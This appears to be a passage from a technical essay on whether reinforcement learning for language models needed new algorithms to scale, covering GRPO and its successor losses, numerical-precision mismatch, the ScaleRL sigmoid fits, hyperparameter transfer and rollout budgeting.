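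The paper roughly estimates the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that its models make them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point if the gain is spread evenly over the 16 points. The paper considers the engineers' figure very likely too high, and it also assumes that the tools had no clear benefit at the start of the period. On these numbers there is no self-sustaining acceleration yet, but the gain per point is probably rising, and an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase.

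If the gain from better algorithms depends on scale, two of these inputs become less reliable. Better algorithms can be treated as equivalent to more compute only if an algorithm's gain is the same at every scale, as the paper acknowledges. And if the gain grows with compute, the historical effect of compute on capability is no longer evidence of what better algorithms would do alone.

The tripling of efficiency each year is also suspect, because some of it may have come from running existing methods on more compute. The paper cites Gundlach and colleagues for yearly efficiency growth of 2.5 times at the frontier but only 1.5 times at small scale. With the other inputs unchanged, the frontier rate raises the threshold from 15% to about 18% per point, and the small-scale rate raises it to about 42%. The higher threshold would apply if frontier research on fixed compute progressed as slowly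 as small-scale research has, but Forethought's argument about newly available methods is a reason to doubt that it would.

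## Did reinforcement learning on language models need new algorithms before it could be scaled?

Most of the gains measured so far come from pretraining, where developers already had recipes that stayed stable as they added compute. They had no such recipe for reinforcement learning when they began to spend heavily on it. In 2025, several laboratories described runs that improved for a while and then collapsed. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, write in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that such a collapse is often irreversible, even after going back to an earlier saved model and retuning the settings.

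### One training step

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied how such runs respond to more compute in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. A training step in their standard setup goes as follows:

1. The program draws 48 maths problems, the prompts, from a collection of about 53,000.
2. The model writes 16 rollouts (complete attempts) for each prompt, or 768 in total. Each can contain up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 tokens of final solution.
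3. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or −1.
4. For each rollout, the program subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts at the same problem. Many versions then divide by the standard deviation of those rewards. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. The optimiser changes the weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely.

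Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are correct. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so training also makes a mistaken step more likely if the attempt ends correctly.

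*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this use of the group average in DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO doesn't need that network, which is usually about as large as the model itself, so it saves a good deal of memory and computation.

### The importance ratio

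Most of the compute in RL goes into generating rollouts, because the model produces them one token at a time. In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, 64 of the 80 chips generate text and the other 16 update the weights. To keep all the chips busy, developers either split a large batch of rollouts into parts and update the weights after each part, or let some chips keep generating text while the others update the weights. Either way, the model learns from text generated with slightly older weights.

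The importance ratio corrects for this:

ratio = (token's probability under the current weights)/(its probability when the model wrote it)

If the model gave a token a probability of 0.10 when writing it and would now give it 0.15, the ratio of new to old probability is 1.5. Weighting the token by 1.5 corrects for the current model being more likely to write it. The correction is right on average, but a few very large ratios can dominate an update and make it erratic.

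PPO and GRPO therefore limit, or clip, the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token in a good rollout has a ratio above 1.2, raising its probability further doesn't improve the training objective, so the token contributes nothing to the update.

### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Using the ratio assumes that the two probabilities differ only because the weights have changed. But developers usually generate rollouts with one program, optimised for speed, and update the weights with another. Even with the same weights and text, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities, because they add numbers in different orders and computers round as they go.

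Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute this mismatch to the number format. Most developers now train in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a very wide range of values but spaces them far apart. The next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078. In FP16, an older 16-bit format with a narrower range, the next number is 1.00098, so rounding errors are about eight times smaller.

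The errors matter more in long rollouts. If the two programs' probabilities differ by 0.05% on each of 10,000 tokens, always in the same direction, their probabilities for the whole rollout differ by a factor of about 150. If the errors have random signs, the difference is only about 5%. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny rounding difference can also send a token to a different expert.

The mismatch can destabilise training because the optimiser improves the probabilities that the training program computes, while the rewards come from text that the generation program produced. Some updates therefore improve the training program's version of the model but not the version that generates the text. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured this in the first ten steps of training a 1.7-billion-parameter model. For 17.3%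 of tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction from the one the advantage indicated. This never happened when the generation program was built to match the training program exactly.

The researchers then used the exact program to test whether the mismatch alone could make training fail. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters twice, changing only the program that generated the rollouts. With the ordinary program, the average training reward climbed to 0.574, then began to fall after step 280 and ended at 0.255. The model's score on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the exact program, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

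In another pair of runs, which used GRPO, the reward started to fall during the first 700 steps. A standard measure of how far the model had moved between updates stayed normal over those steps, so a team relying on it as a warning sign would have missed the problem.

The Chinese company MiniMax ran into the mismatch while training its M1 model. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that rewards did not increase until the team switched the output layer to 32-bit numbers (FP32), which raised the correlation between the two programs' probabilities from about 0.9 to about 0.99. The team had not seen the problem in smaller models with an ordinary design.

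Qi and colleagues cite later tests in which the output-layer fix did not prevent collapse, and they recommend running everything in FP16. BF16's wide range is useful in pretraining, but they argue that it matters less in RL because the sizes of the weights and activations have already settled by then. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch is more than a fixed rounding error. It reports that the mismatch grows along with noise in the updates, and that lowering the learning rate when rollouts suddenly get longer keeps it under control.

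These findings can all be true, because rounding creates the disagreement and large or noisy updates may push the model into states where rounding matters more. Developers have at least four remedies, in the output layer, the number format, the generation program and the learning rate. Only the first two are simple changes of precision, and none is a new learning algorithm in the ordinary sense.

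### What the four losses clip

Other researchers kept the same hardware and programs but changed the training objective, or loss. Their proposals differ mainly in what they do when a ratio gets too large. For example, if the model gave the word "Wait" a probability of 0.01 when writing it in a correct rollout of 5,000 tokens, and now gives it 0.02, the word's ratio is 2.

| Loss | What it limits | Typical upper limit | What happens to "Wait" |
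|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Each token's ratio | 1.2 | It contributes nothing to the update |
| DAPO | Each token's ratio, with more room to rise | 1.28 | It contributes nothing to the update |
| GSPO | The geometric mean of the ratios in a rollout | 1.0004 | It raises the mean by only 0.014%, so it usually counts |
| CISPO | The weight that a token's update receives | 4 to 8 | It counts, with a weight of 2 |

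DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper limit because the usual one restricts rare tokens most. Under the usual limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it stops contributing to the update, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The model therefore increasingly favors what it already tends to write, its rollouts become nearly identical, and fewer problems produce a mix of right and wrong answers to learn from.

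The higher limit was only one of several changes. In *DAPO* (2025), the team started with plain GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 30% on AIME, and added its changes one at a time:

| Change | AIME score after adding it |
|---|---|
| Ignore rollouts that hit the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalise overlong rollouts gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight in the loss | 42% |
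| Replace problems whose rollouts are all right or all wrong | 50% |

DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same starting model with twice as many training steps. The new clipping rule accounts for only 2 of the 20 points gained, although adding the changes in a different order might have divided the credit differently. The largest gain came from choosing which problems to train on.

GSPO, the Qwen team's method, applies the correction to the whole rollout. Zheng and colleagues reason that the correction should match the reward, which is given for a complete answer. They were particularly concerned with mixture-of-experts models. In their 30-billion-parameter model, about 10% of the experts that processed a given rollout changed after a single update, which made the ratios of individual tokens fluctuate sharply. Under GRPO, the model did not converge properly unless the team stored the original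 choice of experts and reused it when computing the ratios. GSPO didn't need this workaround, because changes in individual tokens' ratios largely average out over a rollout.

GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. But it discards every token in a rollout whose mean ratio exceeds the limit, including tokens whose probabilities hardly changed. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that an acceptable mean can hide large shifts in the middle of a long rollout. The theory behind GSPO may not explain its success. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the importance weights from a version of GSPO but kept the clipping, and the learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped.

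MiniMax's method, CISPO, limits a token's weight but keeps the token in the update. Its developers had noticed that GRPO kept discarding words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which often mark a change of direction in a chain of reasoning. These words are rare at first, so their ratios rise quickly when they prove useful. CISPO matched DAPO in half as many training steps on the 32-billion-parameter model that the DAPO team had used. But MiniMax updated its model 16 times on each batch of rollouts, which gives tokens many chances to reach the clipping limit. CISPO's advantage would probably be smaller with fewer updates per batch.

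CISPO combines two older techniques: REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method from 1992, and truncated importance weights, for which Khatri and colleagues cite a 2008 statistics paper. MiniMax's contribution was to recognize that clipping was discarding the wrong tokens and that combining these techniques would keep them.

### ScaleRL and its formula

These papers mostly compared methods at one compute budget or over one training run, so they can't show which method would work best with ten times more compute. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours on one NVIDIA GB200 chip) to study this question. Most experiments trained a language model with 8 billion parameters. Every 100 training steps, the researchers had the model attempt 1,000 held-out maths problems 16 times each and recorded the pass rate, the share of attempts that were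 correct.

They described the pass rate R after C GPU-hours with an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the performance ceiling, which the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how sharply the curve rises around that point. A larger B or a smaller C_mid gets the model close to its ceiling with less compute but doesn't change the ceiling.

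From their tests, the researchers assembled a recipe they call ScaleRL. It combines existing methods:

- the CISPO loss
- FP32 numbers in the output layer
- PipelineRL, in which the generators receive new weights as soon as the trainers finish an update, even in the middle of a rollout
- a phrase that cuts off overlong reasoning and tells the model to give its answer
- filters that drop problems whose rollouts all get the same reward, and problems the model already solves at least 90% of the time
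- particular ways of averaging the loss and scaling the advantages

For the largest run, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours had a ceiling of 0.645 and closely predicted the rest of the run. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours gave the same ceiling. A power law, the usual choice in pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same half of the run, it implied a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem.

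The forecast was easier than the size of the run suggests. With the fitted values for this setup (B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909), the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run therefore tested whether a nearly flat curve would stay nearly flat. This was still a useful test, because other recipes collapsed much earlier. A run with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, was a somewhat harder test. The researchers fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated it to 45,000. Over that range, the model went from about 90% to 98% of its eventual gain.

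### Why more steps can't raise a ceiling

Switching the output layer to FP32 raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an earlier version of the recipe.

Suppose recipe X has a ceiling of 0.52 and recipe Y a ceiling of 0.61. Both start at a pass rate of 0.20 and have B = 2, but X is faster, with a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours against 2,500 for Y. (The ceilings are the measured ones and the other numbers are invented.) After 5,000 GPU-hours, X has a pass rate of 0.20 + 0.32/(1 + (1,000/5,000)²), or 0.508. The same calculation gives the other entries:

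| GPU-hours | Recipe X (ceiling 0.52) | Recipe Y (ceiling 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.360 | 0.257 |
| 2,500 | 0.476 | 0.405 |
| 5,000 | 0.508 | 0.528 |
| 10,000 | 0.517 | 0.586 |
| 100,000 | 0.520 | 0.610 |

A laboratory that compared the two at 2,500 GPU-hours would pick X, even though Y reaches higher pass rates with more compute. The usual measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is also unreliable here because it changes with the target pass rate. To reach a pass rate of 0.36, Y needs twice as much compute as X, so its gain is 0.5. To reach 0.51, X needs about 5,600 GPU-hours and Y about 4,400, a gain of 1.3. At 0.519, the gain is 3.8. Above 0.52, the gain is undefined because X never reaches that level, while Y passes it after about 4,700 GPU-hours.

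The real ceiling of 0.52 is less certain than the example suggests. The first comparisons used runs of only about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because some versions became unstable beyond that. The researchers also usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. Three repeated runs of the finished recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, but those runs were stable and four times as long as the ones in the first comparisons.

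A ceiling also belongs to one model, one dataset and one set of limits. Developers can raise it by spending compute in other ways, as these fitted values for ScaleRL show:

| Setup | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, batch of 768 rollouts | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Same model, batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Same model, rollouts of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
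| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Larger batches and longer rollouts raised the ceiling by 0.035, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway there. Scout, a larger model, has an even higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. A bigger model trained with recipe X might therefore match recipe Y, even though more steps with recipe X alone never would. This makes method and compute partly interchangeable, as long as the developer can change the model.

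### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of ScaleRL mattered, the researchers restored one earlier choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the differences in the ceiling disappeared, with every version ending within about 0.02 of the others, including the one without FP32 and the one that used DAPO's loss instead of CISPO.

The remaining difference was in speed, and more compute can overcome that, unlike a lower ceiling. In this comparison B, which measures speed, was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 for the version with DAPO's loss. If both had the same midpoint, the DAPO version would need 16% more compute than ScaleRL to make 90% of its gain.

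The two sets of tests seem to conflict because they started from different recipes. FP32 made a large difference to a fragile recipe and almost none to a robust one, probably because several parts of ScaleRL protect against the same failure. If the output layer produces slightly wrong ratios, CISPO limits the harm by capping the weights, and fresher rollouts keep the true ratios closer to 1. Removing one part at a time can therefore show that no single part is indispensable, but not that a developer could do without all of them.

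Using all the changes together seems to matter. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. A better clipping limit extended this to about 5,000, FP32 to about 6,000, and CISPO to about 7,000. The combination ran for 100,000 GPU-hours.

Instability often came with truncation, which happens when a rollout reaches its length limit before giving an answer. When 10% to 15% of rollouts were truncated, performance usually fell and did not recover. In ScaleRL runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, the truncated share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. Under a related rule, MiniMax stopped any rollout after 3,000 consecutive tokens that each had a probability above 0.99, because such text was almost always repetitive.

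The researchers write in their main text that PipelineRL reaches a similar ceiling to the older arrangement, but in an appendix they write that it changes the ceiling. The 16,000-hour comparison supports the main text. Part of PipelineRL's advantage comes from leaving chips idle less often, which reduces GPU-hours but not FLOPs.

### How much depends on the clipping value

DAPO may also have looked worse in the first comparison because of its upper clipping limit, according to an appendix to the study. As the researchers raised the limit, the fitted ceiling rose, reached a best range and then fell. Most settings only change how fast a run improves, but this one changed the level of performance it would eventually reach. A team that copied the clipping value from another project could therefore conclude that the method had stopped improving when the problem was the clipping value.

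CISPO was much less sensitive to the choice of limit, and limits of 4, 5 and 8 gave nearly the same results. Small changes also made little difference with GSPO, but only after the researchers had found the right order of magnitude. The published values, 0.0003 and 0.0004, did not work well for their model, but values about ten times larger did.

GSPO had a worse problem, as several runs diverged partway through. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers could recover by restarting from an earlier saved copy, but with Scout this failed repeatedly. They looked for a bug and did not find one. The Qwen team, by contrast, reported that GSPO made mixture-of-experts training stable, and used it in the Qwen3 models. The teams had different models, software and clipping ranges, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

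CISPO's main benefit is that it works without careful tuning. A well-tuned DAPO can reach about the same ceiling, but finding the right clipping value takes additional runs, and comparisons of the final runs rarely include the compute used for tuning. Whether a value found in small experiments also works in large ones is a separate question.

### Later tests of the sigmoid

Several teams have since used the same formula. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applied it to a system that learns to prove theorems, and the fitted ceiling varied by only 1.1% when the researchers left out part of the data.

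The formula works less well for unstable runs. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) had to abandon it for those runs and use the best score before the collapse as the ceiling. A sigmoid can only rise and level off, so an early fit cannot predict that a recipe will fail later. Developers can use the formula to rank stable recipes, but they still have to run each recipe to find out whether it is stable.

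The ceiling itself is also in some doubt. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the curve usually flattens only late in training, beyond the budget of most research teams. Before that, a simpler formula with no ceiling, in which performance rises by a fixed amount with every doubling of compute, fits about as well. Both formulas predicted maths results reliably up to twice the compute used for fitting, but were less reliable on coding and planning, where training was noisier. A ceiling estimated from a short run therefore depends partly on the choice of formula.

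Where researchers can measure it, the ceiling on RL performance seems to depend heavily on the starting model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher ceiling, though the researchers had enough data to fit ceilings only for models with 20 million parameters. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared models before and after RL and found that they improved mostly by finishing more answers within the length limit and using known steps more reliably. The trained models rarely used a decisive step that the original model lacked. Better RL algorithms may therefore bring a model closer to a limit largely set by pretraining.

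The evidence is thinner for agents, which use tools over many turns to complete a task. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* that a practical recipe for scaling RL in such settings "remains elusive". By October, *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported some success in predicting how to divide a training budget. Its researchers fitted their rule to models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, then tested it on a 14-billion-parameter model with four times the largest budget used in the fit. The predicted division led to a success rate of about 51%, compared with 47% for an allocation borrowed from Chinchilla and 43% for a naive one. The gain was equivalent to using 1.4 to 1.7 times as much compute.

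That saving is useful, but it came from dividing the budget better and doesn't show whether an agent's training would stay stable at 100,000 GPU-hours. Some tasks may also lack a predictable curve. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found such curves for two video games in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, but they argue against expecting them in arbitrary environments.

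### Which changes were enabling?

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the main evidence that RL could be scaled up without the newer loss functions. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO, before DAPO, GSPO or CISPO had appeared, and according to Khatri and colleagues the run took 100,000 GPU-hours on older H800 chips. When Khatri and colleagues tried a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's, it became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, which they attribute to truncated rollouts. The DAPO team also failed at first to match DeepSeek's results and suspected that the published account left out critical details. GRPO could evidently support a large run, but only with additional knowledge that other teams had to rediscover.

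Some of that knowledge was necessary for scaling, because without it more compute was wasted. The two programs' probabilities had to agree closely, because otherwise rewards stopped growing or collapsed. Truncation also had to stay low, and mixture-of-experts models trained with GRPO needed some way to handle the changing choice of experts. Each of these problems has more than one solution, so no particular published method was indispensable.

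A default setting could also stop a run from learning. MiniMax found that most gradients in its RL training were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴, while the usual stabilising constant in Adam is 10⁻⁸. Adam divides each update by the gradient's typical size plus this constant, so the steps would have been about a million times too small. The team fixed this by changing the constant to 10⁻¹⁵, a one-line change that more compute could not have replaced.

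Other changes mainly saved compute, including GRPO's removal of the second network, PipelineRL, and the different ways of averaging losses and scaling advantages. DAPO's replacement of uninformative problems probably did too, because training reached the same performance faster with it. CISPO is harder to classify because it raised the ceiling of a weak recipe but saved only a modest amount of compute in a strong one.

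The two groups are hard to separate because developers created some of the problems by trying to save compute. They use a separate program for generation because it is faster, and they learn from old rollouts because waiting for new ones would leave chips idle. In the 2026 experiment with exactly matching programs, the 30-billion-parameter model trained stably with REINFORCE, which used each batch for a single update and did not clip ratios. Without the shortcuts, an algorithm from 1992 was enough, at least for a run of that length. However, the exact program was slower, so a laboratory using it would have got fewer rollouts from the same chips. On this evidence, the new losses were needed to make fast RL stable, but slow RL might have scaled without them.

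Larger models may need such fixes more. When Khatri and colleagues removed FP32 from the finished recipe, it made little difference at 8 billion parameters, but on the larger Scout model, the version with FP32 scaled better. MiniMax had also seen no mismatch problem in its smaller models.

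## Can RL settings be carried from small runs to large ones?

In pretraining, a bad learning rate makes the model learn less from its text but doesn't change the text. In reinforcement learning, it also changes the training data, because the model learns from its own attempts. For example, if an oversized step makes a language model answer a problem the same way every time, the model stops learning from that problem. The effects of a small error in a setting can therefore compound during training, and they may differ between a small model and a large one.

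muP's derivation assumes a fixed dataset, and theorists have only begun to relax that assumption for RL. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) extends one theory of very wide networks to data that change from batch to batch, but it is the theory of the lazy regime, in which features hardly move. In practice, larger networks often do worse in RL. Creus Castanyer, Obando Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the changing data in combination with badly behaved gradients. They blame the gradients on poor choices of architecture, which developers can fix.

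Predicting a large run's performance is also different from predicting its best settings. The ScaleRL researchers forecast the end of a long run from its first half, keeping the recipe unchanged throughout. Such a forecast can be accurate even if another clipping limit would have produced a better result. muP, by contrast, gives developers a learning rate for the large model but no estimate of its score.

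### CompleteP in agents that learn from scratch

*CompleteP for RL* (Lee, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests hyperparameter transfer in RL directly. It compares CompleteP, which extends muP to networks of different depths, with the neural tangent kernel (NTK) parametrization. The two schemes differ in how they scale the initial weights and the connections between layers, so a developer can switch between them without changing the architecture. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that large networks don't learn features under the NTK scheme.

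Agents trained with CompleteP learned more efficiently, and settings that worked for smaller networks carried over more reliably to larger ones. These were the kind of agents that researchers train for robotics and control, not language models. They start from random weights and learn by trial and error, and they may need to change their features a great deal because their experiences late in training can look nothing like their early ones. But a language model starts RL with features that pretraining has already formed.

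The NTK scheme is a good baseline for testing the theory, which predicts that the scheme will fail at large sizes. But outperforming it doesn't show how much a developer would gain over the standard parametrization with a learning rate tuned at each size, which is the more practical comparison.

A smaller study got a less favourable result for muP. In *Scaling Limits of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained networks of different widths to balance a pole on a moving cart. muP prevented training from diverging at every setting tested, but its agents reached a return of only 49.7, compared with 72.1 for the lazy scheme and 79.6 for a third scheme that diverged at large widths. An agent that masters this task reaches 500, so none of the three schemes learned it well. At returns this low, the ranking means little, and the stability finding is more useful.

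### A million environments at once

A run can also grow by gathering more experience with a network of the same size. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) used simulated robots and physics puzzles to study how PPO's settings should change in that case.

In each round of PPO, the agent acts in many parallel copies of a simulated environment, and the optimiser then makes several passes over the resulting data, split into minibatches. Beukman and colleagues treat each round as one step of a larger optimisation. The size of that step is how far the agent's behaviour moves, which depends on clipping and the number of passes. The step's noise depends on how much data the agent gathered.

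Their toy problem shows how a run can stall. An optimiser looks for the lowest point of a bowl in 50 dimensions, and every gradient it receives contains random noise. With step size η and the noise level they chose, it ends up hovering around the bottom at a typical distance that we can calculate:

distance = √(9η/(4(1 − η)))

At a step size of η = 0.5, the distance is 1.5, and taking more steps doesn't reduce it. Lowering η to 0.1 reduces it to 0.5, as does keeping η at 0.5 and averaging nine gradients at each step. With the smaller η it takes longer to reach that distance, while averaging uses nine times as many gradients per step.

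PPO agents behaved the same way. Those with too large a step kept changing without improving. When the researchers tightened the limit on how far a stalled agent's behaviour could move, the agent immediately began to improve again and reached the level of one trained under the tighter limit from the start. Loosening the limit made a good agent fall back to the lower plateau. Tuning the optimiser's learning rate couldn't make up for too large a step, and roughly the same learning rate was best whatever the limit.

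In these experiments, the best step size shrank as the training budget grew. Large steps often give the fastest learning at first, but progress later stalls, so a developer who tunes on short runs can choose a step size that is too large for a long one.

Adding environments makes the step smaller and the data less noisy, but the developer still has to decide how the optimiser should use the extra data. Beukman and colleagues recommend keeping the minibatch size and learning rate fixed and using more minibatches. Their baseline ran 2,048 environments for 256 steps per round, which gives 524,288 transitions (single steps of experience), split into 32 minibatches of 16,384. With 1,048,576 environments, each round gives 512 times as much data, so by this rule the optimiser should use 16,384 minibatches of the original size.

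Earlier researchers working on robot hands had broken the rule. When they used 24,576 environments, they raised the minibatch size from the usual 16,384 to 98,304 without changing the learning rate. Beukman and colleagues restored the old size and changed nothing else. Both plain PPO and SAPG, the new algorithm from the earlier work, then did much better, but the gap between them narrowed, so part of SAPG's apparent advantage had come from a setting that held plain PPO back.

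Their own largest run followed the rule only partly. Using 16,384 minibatches would have been slow, and the existing code didn't allow it, so they used 1,024, each 16 times the original size, and multiplied the learning rate by 4, the square root of 16. A version with 8,192 minibatches learned slightly more from the same data but took much longer. With the original 32 minibatches, each 512 times larger, the agents did far worse, and on the most complex puzzles the program ran out of memory.

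The task in that run was Kinetix, a large family of randomly generated physics puzzles. With the standard setup, the agent stopped improving before 10 billion transitions and then got worse. With a million environments on 128 GPUs, it was still improving at a trillion transitions. Collecting that much data took about 3,700 rounds, whereas the standard setup would have needed 1.9 million.

Cutting the learning rate to a fifth also avoided the early plateau with 8,192 environments, without adding environments, but training was then too slow to use a trillion transitions in a reasonable time. Some of the improvement from adding environments may have come from variety, because nearly every environment in Kinetix is a different puzzle. All of these tasks also give the agent frequent feedback, whereas RL on language models usually gives a single reward at the end of a long answer. But larger batches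 raised the performance ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments, which Beukman and colleagues cite as a sign that their account may extend to language models.

### Dividing a budget of rollouts

For language models, the closest thing to a set of scaling rules comes from Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*. They used about 120,000 hours on NVIDIA H200 chips to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, mostly with GRPO. They measured compute in rollouts:

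C = B × n × M

B is the number of problems in each batch, n is the number of rollouts per problem, and M is the number of updates. With C fixed, raising any one of these means lowering another.

The best number of rollouts per problem (n) rose with the budget and then levelled off, following an S-shaped curve on logarithmic scales. The number of problems per batch (B) mattered much less. On a set of fairly easy problems, varying n changed the final score by 9.2%, while varying B changed it by only 1.9%. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise choosing n from the fitted curve, using the smallest B that keeps training stable, and putting the rest of the budget into updates. The learning rate should grow with the square root of B × n, from 10⁻⁶ at 1,024 rollouts per update.

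Take a budget of 1,048,576 rollouts, with 32 problems per batch. The easy set has about 6,000 problems, so the options work out as follows:

| Rollouts per problem | Rollouts per update | Updates | Learning rate | Passes through the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 4,096 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 22 |
| 64 | 2,048 | 512 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 |
| 512 | 16,384 | 64 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 |

With n = 512 rollouts per problem, the model would get only 64 updates and see about a third of the problems. With 16 times the budget, it would get 1,024 updates and go through the problems more than five times. A value of n that is too large for a small budget can therefore be the best choice for a large one, so a developer who copies n from a small run will probably set it too low.

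Larger groups help in different ways on hard and easy problems. If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including at least one success, and a group of 128 has a 72% chance. On easy problems, larger groups mainly made the model more consistent, so it more often got all four of its test answers right.

A larger group also gives a more accurate average reward, but the added accuracy mattered little. Cheng and colleagues generated 256 rollouts per problem, used all of them to calculate the average, and trained on only 64. This worked about as well as generating only 64 and training on all of them, and less well than training on all 256.

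In theory, when a model trains on a single problem, more updates should help more than larger groups. With thousands of problems, an update that helps on one can undo progress on another. After training with small groups, the model almost never solved some problems that it had solved 30% to 60% of the time before training. Larger groups made progress more even across problems.

The curve had a similar shape across models and problem sets, but its values differed. On the easy set, the best n levelled off at 512, and raising n to 2,048 brought no improvement. With only 500 training problems, the best n levelled off at 256, and it was also lower on hard problems. It varied between models as well. A developer still has to run small experiments on the actual model and problems to find the curve, which may flatten only beyond the budgets tested.

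Some settings didn't carry over even at the same model size. Training on easy problems went best with two added terms in the objective, one that kept the model's answers varied and one that kept the model close to its starting point. The same terms made training on hard problems unstable.

The evidence for the square-root learning-rate rule is also narrow. Cheng and colleagues compared it with two alternatives only at 8,192 rollouts per update, where a constant rate learned more slowly and a proportional one was unstable. They then used the rule for batches of up to 65,536, where it gives a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶. The rule is at least consistent with the PPO results, in which Beukman and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed when they added minibatches of the same size and applied the square-root rule when they made each minibatch larger.

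### Reusing old experience

PPO and GRPO need a steady supply of fresh attempts from the current model. That is affordable for a language model or a simulator but not for a physical robot, which may need someone standing by to reset it. Off-policy methods can learn from old experience as well. The most common is Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the value Q of taking an action in a given situation. It adjusts each estimate towards a target:

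target = reward + γ × (highest estimated value in the next situation)

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, found that value-based RL methods can scale predictably. The developer chooses the updates-to-data ratio, which is the number of updates the network makes for each new step of experience. Raising the ratio from 1 to 8 uses more compute but may need less data. For a given level of performance, the required data and compute lie on a curve, and the ratio determines the position on it. Researchers can estimate this curve from small runs and extrapolate to larger ones. The curve can help them choose the ratio as well as predict how much data and compute training will need.

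Seohong Park, who works mainly on off-policy methods, argues in *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that this kind of progress means solving more tasks of similar difficulty, and that solving longer tasks is harder. He doubts that current Q-learning can handle tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions. Part of his evidence is that AlphaGo, OpenAI's Dota 2 system and RL on language models all relied on fresh experience, and he knows of no comparable success with Q-learning.

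He thinks the difficulty is that the target contains one of the network's own estimates, so errors pass from each step to the one before. If each step adds an overestimate of 0.01 and γ is 0.999, the errors add up to 6.3 over 1,000 steps, far more than a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. If each target instead used the actual rewards from ten steps before turning to an estimate, the error would be added only 100 times, and the total would fall to 0.64.

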